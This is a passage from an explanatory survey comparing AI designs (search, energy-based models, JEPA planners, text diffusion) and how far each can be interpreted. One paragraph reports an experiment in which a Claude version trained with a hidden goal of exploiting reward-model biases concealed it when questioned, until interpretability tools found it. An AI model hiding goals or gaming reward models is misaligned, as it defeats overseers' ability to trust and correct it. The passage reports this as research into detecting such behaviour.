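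An outside search program therefore has a large advantage over a direct answer but a much smaller one over a written search with marked branches. One remaining difference is that the program has to choose according to its record, while a language model can write out a correct result and then give a different final answer, as some of the models Kelly and colleagues tested did.

### Why did the system prefer one alternative?

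DeepMind's researchers have had access to records of AlphaZero's searches from the start, but they still had to study its network to learn what its evaluations of positions depended on. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's activations. They also tried to predict the network's value output from a small set of these concepts. Early in training, the value depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. Subtler concepts, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, became important later.

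This gives a rough idea of why AlphaZero might prefer one position to another, but only in terms of concepts that people had already defined. Probes alone can't show that the network uses those concepts.

Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They took positions in which the search rated one line of play clearly above others, and compared the network's activations along that line with those along the lower-rated lines. They used the differences to find directions in the activations that might represent a concept. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it helped teach another network to play more like AlphaZero, and discarded directions that human games already seemed to cover.

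The remaining directions had no names or descriptions. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn from them by giving four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then showing them the lines AlphaZero had calculated. All four did better afterwards on new puzzles about the same concepts. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to show how well the method works in general.

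The search record helped in this work by supplying rejected lines for comparison, which a network that chose moves in one pass would not have provided. But turning the record into an explanation also required access to the activations, a second network to filter the results, and some of the best chess players in the world to interpret them.

Bengio and colleagues expected a similar limit in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. They wrote that the system's intuitive answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", and compared them to a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow. The physicist knows the equations but can't put the intuition into words. To address this, they proposed letting people ask for more detail about any part of an explanation.

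In the drug example, a reader could ask why the drug has an 80% chance of working if the trial was randomised. The Explainer might suggest statements about the number of patients or how the drug acts in the body, and the Predictor would give each statement a probability. The reader could keep asking, but every answer would include new probabilities from a forward pass. These probabilities concern narrower questions, which may be easier to test against evidence, but they don't make the network's computation any more visible.

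Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that the network might also hold beliefs that the Explainer's statements can't express. They argue that a hidden aim would either show up in the explanations or require a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions, which training would make unlikely. This is an argument about safety, and it could succeed even if many of the Predictor's individual judgements could not be explained.

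### How much can researchers trace in a combined pass?

An attribution graph is the most detailed way to explain why a language model produced a particular token. The findings about rhymes and arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from this method. Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable network as a substitute for the model, and the graph shows which of that network's features led to the token, directly or through other features. They remove the least important features, then group and label the rest by hand.

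For the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues also tested it on the real one. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Together, the graph and the test explain why the model gave one answer and not another, which a record of candidates and scores would not have done.

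Such explanations are hard to get. The method succeeds on only about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their published successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Every graph includes "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, which stand for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The method also takes as given the attention patterns that determine which earlier words each position draws on. A graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model drew on it.

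Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. If each token took three hours, a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Longer texts would also make each graph harder to read. Anthropic expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to analyze the long chains of thought that current models write.

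These figures date from March 2025 and concern one small model, so the success rate may well be higher now. By 2026, researchers were using interpretable features on a wider range of networks, including open language models (Hanna and Ameisen) and Leela (Lin and colleagues). Both groups explained selected behaviours, such as the choice between "a" and "an" or one missed checkmate, but this is still far from explaining whichever answer a user asks about.

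Lin and colleagues' work also shows that researchers still need this kind of tracing when a system has separate parts, since Leela's separate search and value output couldn't reveal why its policy undervalued the checkmate. Separation can show researchers which component to examine, and a component with a narrower job might be easier to trace, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of system directly.

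Looking inside a network can also reveal things that don't show in its outputs. In another experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. The model tended to avoid revealing this goal when they asked about it directly, but they found features for those biases inside the network. A separate critic with a hidden preference could leave a record of ordinary-looking scores, and people would need the same tools to find the preference.

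## Would models that revise whole answers avoid the problem?

Drexler's and Bengio's designs could still use language models that write one token at a time. LeCun wants to replace token-by-token writing with a procedure that keeps revising a complete answer or plan until it scores well. Other researchers have built models that fill in text in any order, or that adjust their internal state before each token. These designs differ a lot in how far they separate scoring from search.

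### Scoring a whole answer

An energy-based model is a network that reads a question $q$ and a complete candidate answer $x$ and returns a single number, the energy $E(q, x)$. Good answers should get low energy and bad ones high energy. A separate procedure then looks for a candidate with low energy. To turn energies into probabilities, the model needs the formula

$$P(x \mid q) = \frac{e^{-E(q,x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(q,x')}$$

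where the sum covers every possible answer $x'$.

Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, use logical formulas as an example, with the number of violated brackets as the energy. Take the formula $(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$ again. Of its 16 assignments, 11 have energy 0, four have energy 1 and one has energy 2, so

$$Z = 11 + 4e^{-1} + e^{-2} \approx 12.6$$

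and each satisfying assignment has a probability of about 7.9%.

For ordinary text, nobody can compute $Z$, because it sums over every possible answer. With Qwen3-32B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, there are about $10^{518}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model instead sums over the vocabulary once per token, which takes about 15 million terms for an answer of that length. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments instead of all at once.

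Choosing between two candidates doesn't require $Z$, because $Z$ cancels when one probability is divided by the other. But the system still has to find a good candidate, and Du and colleagues point out that the usual methods, such as generating many answers and rejecting most of them, are slow. An energy-based model therefore gets around Lin, Jaech and colleagues' theorem only by shifting the hard computation from the network to the search.

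A learned energy function can make the search easier by indicating which small changes would improve a candidate. *Energy-Based Transformers*, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, work this way. As *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) explains, the system starts with several random candidates $\hat{y}$, represented as lists of numbers, and repeatedly moves each one downhill:

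$$\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(q, \hat{y})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The system then keeps the candidate with the lowest energy. But an energy function, like other learned scoring functions, may assign the lowest energy to a wrong answer.

### LeCun's planning systems

LeCun left Meta to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had raised $1.03 billion by March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI argues that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, so its models predict an abstract representation of the scene instead of every pixel. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

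Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe how such a system plans. An encoder turns a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal into vectors. A predictor then estimates the vector that would follow each action. If $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted vector after $H$ actions and $g$ is the goal's vector, the planner looks for

$$a^* = \underset{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}}{\arg\min}\; \lVert \hat{z}_H - g \rVert^2$$

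The squared distance serves as the energy, and the planner can change any action in the sequence before the robot moves.

H-JEPA does this at several levels. The top level makes a coarse plan with a few long steps, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the level below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, going from one level to three raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. When Zhang and colleagues used the higher levels to score plans but not to set subgoals, the three-level model succeeded only about 21% to 22% of the time, so most of the improvement depended on dividing the search into subgoals.

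Errors still compound when whole plans are compared, because the predictor uses its own output to predict each next step. To limit this, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta trained the models in *RoboJEPA* (2026) partly on the models' own predictions. The largest predictor has 8 billion parameters. On a real robot arm, larger models were better at grasping, lifting and placing objects. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking up an object.

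Searching over a learned score can also find answers that score well but are wrong. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) note that a plan can get close to the goal's vector even though its predicted outcome, once decoded, doesn't match the goal. They added a better starting plan, a stronger search method and a second energy term that checks the decoded outcome. Together these changes raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, so the result doesn't show how much the check alone contributed.

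Planning this way is slow because H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and adjusts each one over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces those rounds with a network that proposes several plans in one pass. This is amortised optimisation again, although the system still compares the plans and selects the best one before acting.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) mentions another limitation, that its JEPA planner needs a goal when it plans. A robot can use a picture of the finished task. Someone asking a question usually can't supply a representation of the correct answer, so a version for text would need some other way to score correctness.

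These systems choose actions and don't answer questions in text, so their results can't show whether LeCun's approach would make a chatbot more reliable. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports on an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say a small model represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger. That may be an important advantage, but a better representation could help a system whether or not it has a separate search.

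### Refining an internal state before each token

Some language models use energy in a more limited way, adjusting an internal vector to lower its energy before they write each token. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Each model starts with a random vector $z$, whose energy is one of the network's outputs, and uses the adjusted $z$ to predict the next token. In the training settings the paper lists, the model adjusts $z$ only once per token.

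Pu and colleagues compared these energy-based models with ordinary GPT-style models trained on the same number of tokens. They predicted new text better and scored higher on most of 26 other tasks. On one collection of training text, they needed 3.5 to 5.1 billion tokens to match ordinary models trained on 7 billion, although the savings listed alongside these figures don't agree with them. Each downhill step requires running the network forwards and backwards, so equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computation.

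The energy in this design doesn't score whole answers. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next token, so a low-energy vector need not lead to a correct answer. The model also can't revise a token after writing it.

Jafari and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a similar refinement in *Closed-Loop Transformers*, using an energy that is lower when a state is consistent with the model's own predictions and memories. One part of the energy is low whenever the model is confident in its next token, even if that token is wrong. They tested the method only on parity, which asks whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Accuracy improved by 3.28% on average and by 8.07% on 192-digit strings, where an ordinary Transformer's accuracy was close to chance. Inference took about three times as long. A model that could write a running tally would need only a simple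 step per digit.

Du and colleagues' own model shows why such comparisons should control for computation. Before predicting each token, the model samples several possible continuations and processes them. On strings drawn from logical formulas, a model with three ordinary layers and one look-ahead layer predicted 88.9% of symbols correctly, compared with 87.5% for three ordinary layers and 88.6% for five. But on some tasks, they found that the model seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using the continuations' content.

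### How text diffusion works

Text diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, the network reads the question and everything filled in so far, then predicts all the missing tokens. The program keeps the predictions the network is most confident about and leaves the rest blank for the next step. Developers train the network to fill in randomly hidden parts of real texts.

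People often describe this as revising a whole answer, but the usual version doesn't change a token after filling it in. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_n$ is the order in which the model fills the positions, one at a time, the probability of the text is

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \dots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}})$$

This is the same chain rule that autoregressive models use, in a different order. LeCun's compounding argument applies to it too, since a wrong token stays wrong. But the model can fill in the easy parts first and use them as clues for the harder ones.

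Filling several blanks in one step is faster but can introduce a new kind of error. Suppose a model has worked out that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, in either order. Each blank has an even chance of being 83 or 97. If the program fills both at once, half the time it will write 83 × 83 or 97 × 97. Filling one blank first avoids this, because the second prediction can then depend on the first.

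### Where diffusion helps most

Constraint puzzles should favour diffusion, since every part of the solution has to fit every other part. In Sudoku, an autoregressive model has to fill in the first square first, however hard it is. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, trained diffusion and autoregressive models on 100,000 Sudoku puzzles. A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles, while its autoregressive counterpart solved 20.7%. LLaMA, a pretrained autoregressive model with 13 billion parameters, solved 32.9%.

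Ye and colleagues also tested Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 16, 4, 40 and 51 can make 87: 16 / 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. The autoregressive model began with 51 − 40 = 11 and 16 × 4 = 64. After that it could no longer reach 87, and it wrote "11+64=87". This kind of error was typical of the model, whose arithmetic was wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations. The researchers call this "the regretful compromise", and it is a clear example of harm from committing too early.

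| Model | Parameters | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, trained from scratch | 85 million | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoregressive, trained to write out searches | 250 million | 54.2% | not tested |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion, one step | 85 million | 75% | 12.7% |
| Diffusion, many steps | 85 million | 91.5% | 46.6% |

The one-step diffusion model fills in every blank at once, so it can't build on earlier choices. With four numbers, it achieves nearly two thirds of the multi-step model's improvement over an autoregressive model of the same size. Most of the benefit there must come from the training and from letting every position use information from every other. With five numbers, one step achieves less than a fifth of the improvement, so repeated steps, which also add computation, matter much more on harder problems. The order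 of filling also affects accuracy. With four numbers, the model solved 91.5% of problems when it filled in its most confident tokens first, compared with 85.6% in a random order.

Ye and colleagues attribute the benefit of diffusion training to the variety of examples it creates. An autoregressive model always predicts a given token from the text to its left, while a diffusion model is also trained to predict it when most of the solution is already visible. The easier versions help it learn the harder ones, much as nearby targets helped Frydenlund's models learn to follow paths. On Ye and colleagues' own path-finding task, a small diffusion model was perfect, while autoregressive models trained on the same data did little better than guessing when a choice required looking more than one step ahead. An autoregressive model scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters still didn't solve the task, but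 a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters did.

Autoregressive models, which write from left to right, can also do well on these puzzles if they write out a good search. On the Game of 24, Ye and colleagues' diffusion model solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 18.8% for an autoregressive model that answered directly. Kim, Doo and Seo's language model, which wrote out whole search trees, solved more than either. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison isn't fair.

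### What diffusion costs on ordinary text

On general text, autoregressive models use training computation much more efficiently than diffusion models. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters and measured how much computation each type needed to predict new text equally well.

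| Diffusion model | Training computation, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Fills in the whole text in any order | 12.8 times |
| Works in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Works in blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3 times |
| Works in blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Works in blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

Earlier research put the gap at about 16 times, partly because it scored diffusion models on random filling orders that they don't use in practice. The block models write blocks from left to right and choose the order only within each block. They also use a more efficient network, which accounts for some of their advantage over the model in the first row. Still, diffusion models need less extra training the more closely they resemble autoregressive ones.

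Nearly all large diffusion language models now generate text in blocks, usually of 4 to 32 tokens. These models can't go back and fix an early paragraph after writing a later one. Developers use diffusion mainly because it is fast. Wang and colleagues cite open models that produce text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models, with similar accuracy.

### What do these designs separate?

Wyatt and colleagues group diffusion and energy-based methods together because both can refine a whole output over several rounds. The two seem less similar in which component judges the output.

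| Design | What finds candidates | What scores them | When a choice becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | An optimiser that adjusts the actions | Distance to the goal, as predicted by the world model | When the robot acts |
| OpenEBFM | Downhill steps on an internal vector | A second output of the same network | After each token |
| Text diffusion | A network that fills in blanks | The same network's confidence | When the model fills in a blank |

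In a JEPA planner, people can change the scoring or the search without retraining the world model, as Pham and Bera did. A diffusion model doesn't allow this, because it uses the same probabilities to propose a token and to determine whether to keep it. It repeats this combined computation many times, so its success on Sudoku is evidence against the idea that solving such puzzles requires separate components for proposing and judging.

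Researchers have not yet compared a model that scores and revises whole answers with an autoregressive model on general language tasks, using equal computation for both. Miranda thinks the interesting comparison would also use the same model size and data. He suggests converting an existing language model into an energy-based one, which would preserve most of what it has learned.

### Are they easier to interpret?

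H-JEPA's plans are partly visible. Zhang and colleagues trained decoders that turn the predicted vectors back into pictures, so a person can see which part of the maze the robot is heading for. Probes showed that the higher levels keep the robot's location but lose the position of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. This pattern did not appear in every environment. The planner chooses by comparing vectors and never uses the pictures, so a picture may leave out something that affected the choice.

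An energy score alone explains very little. If the score counts violated brackets in a formula, a reader can check which brackets an answer violates. A learned energy of 2.7 has no such breakdown, so understanding it would require studying the network, as with AlphaZero's value output.

People can see which blanks a diffusion model filled first and how confident it was. In Sudoku, this might show that the model started with the squares that have only one possible digit, but it wouldn't show how the network worked out those digits. Refining an internal vector before each token may make a model harder to interpret because, like reasoning in hidden vectors, it adds computation that never appears in the text. Neither approach has been shown to be easier to interpret than an autoregressive model of similar ability.
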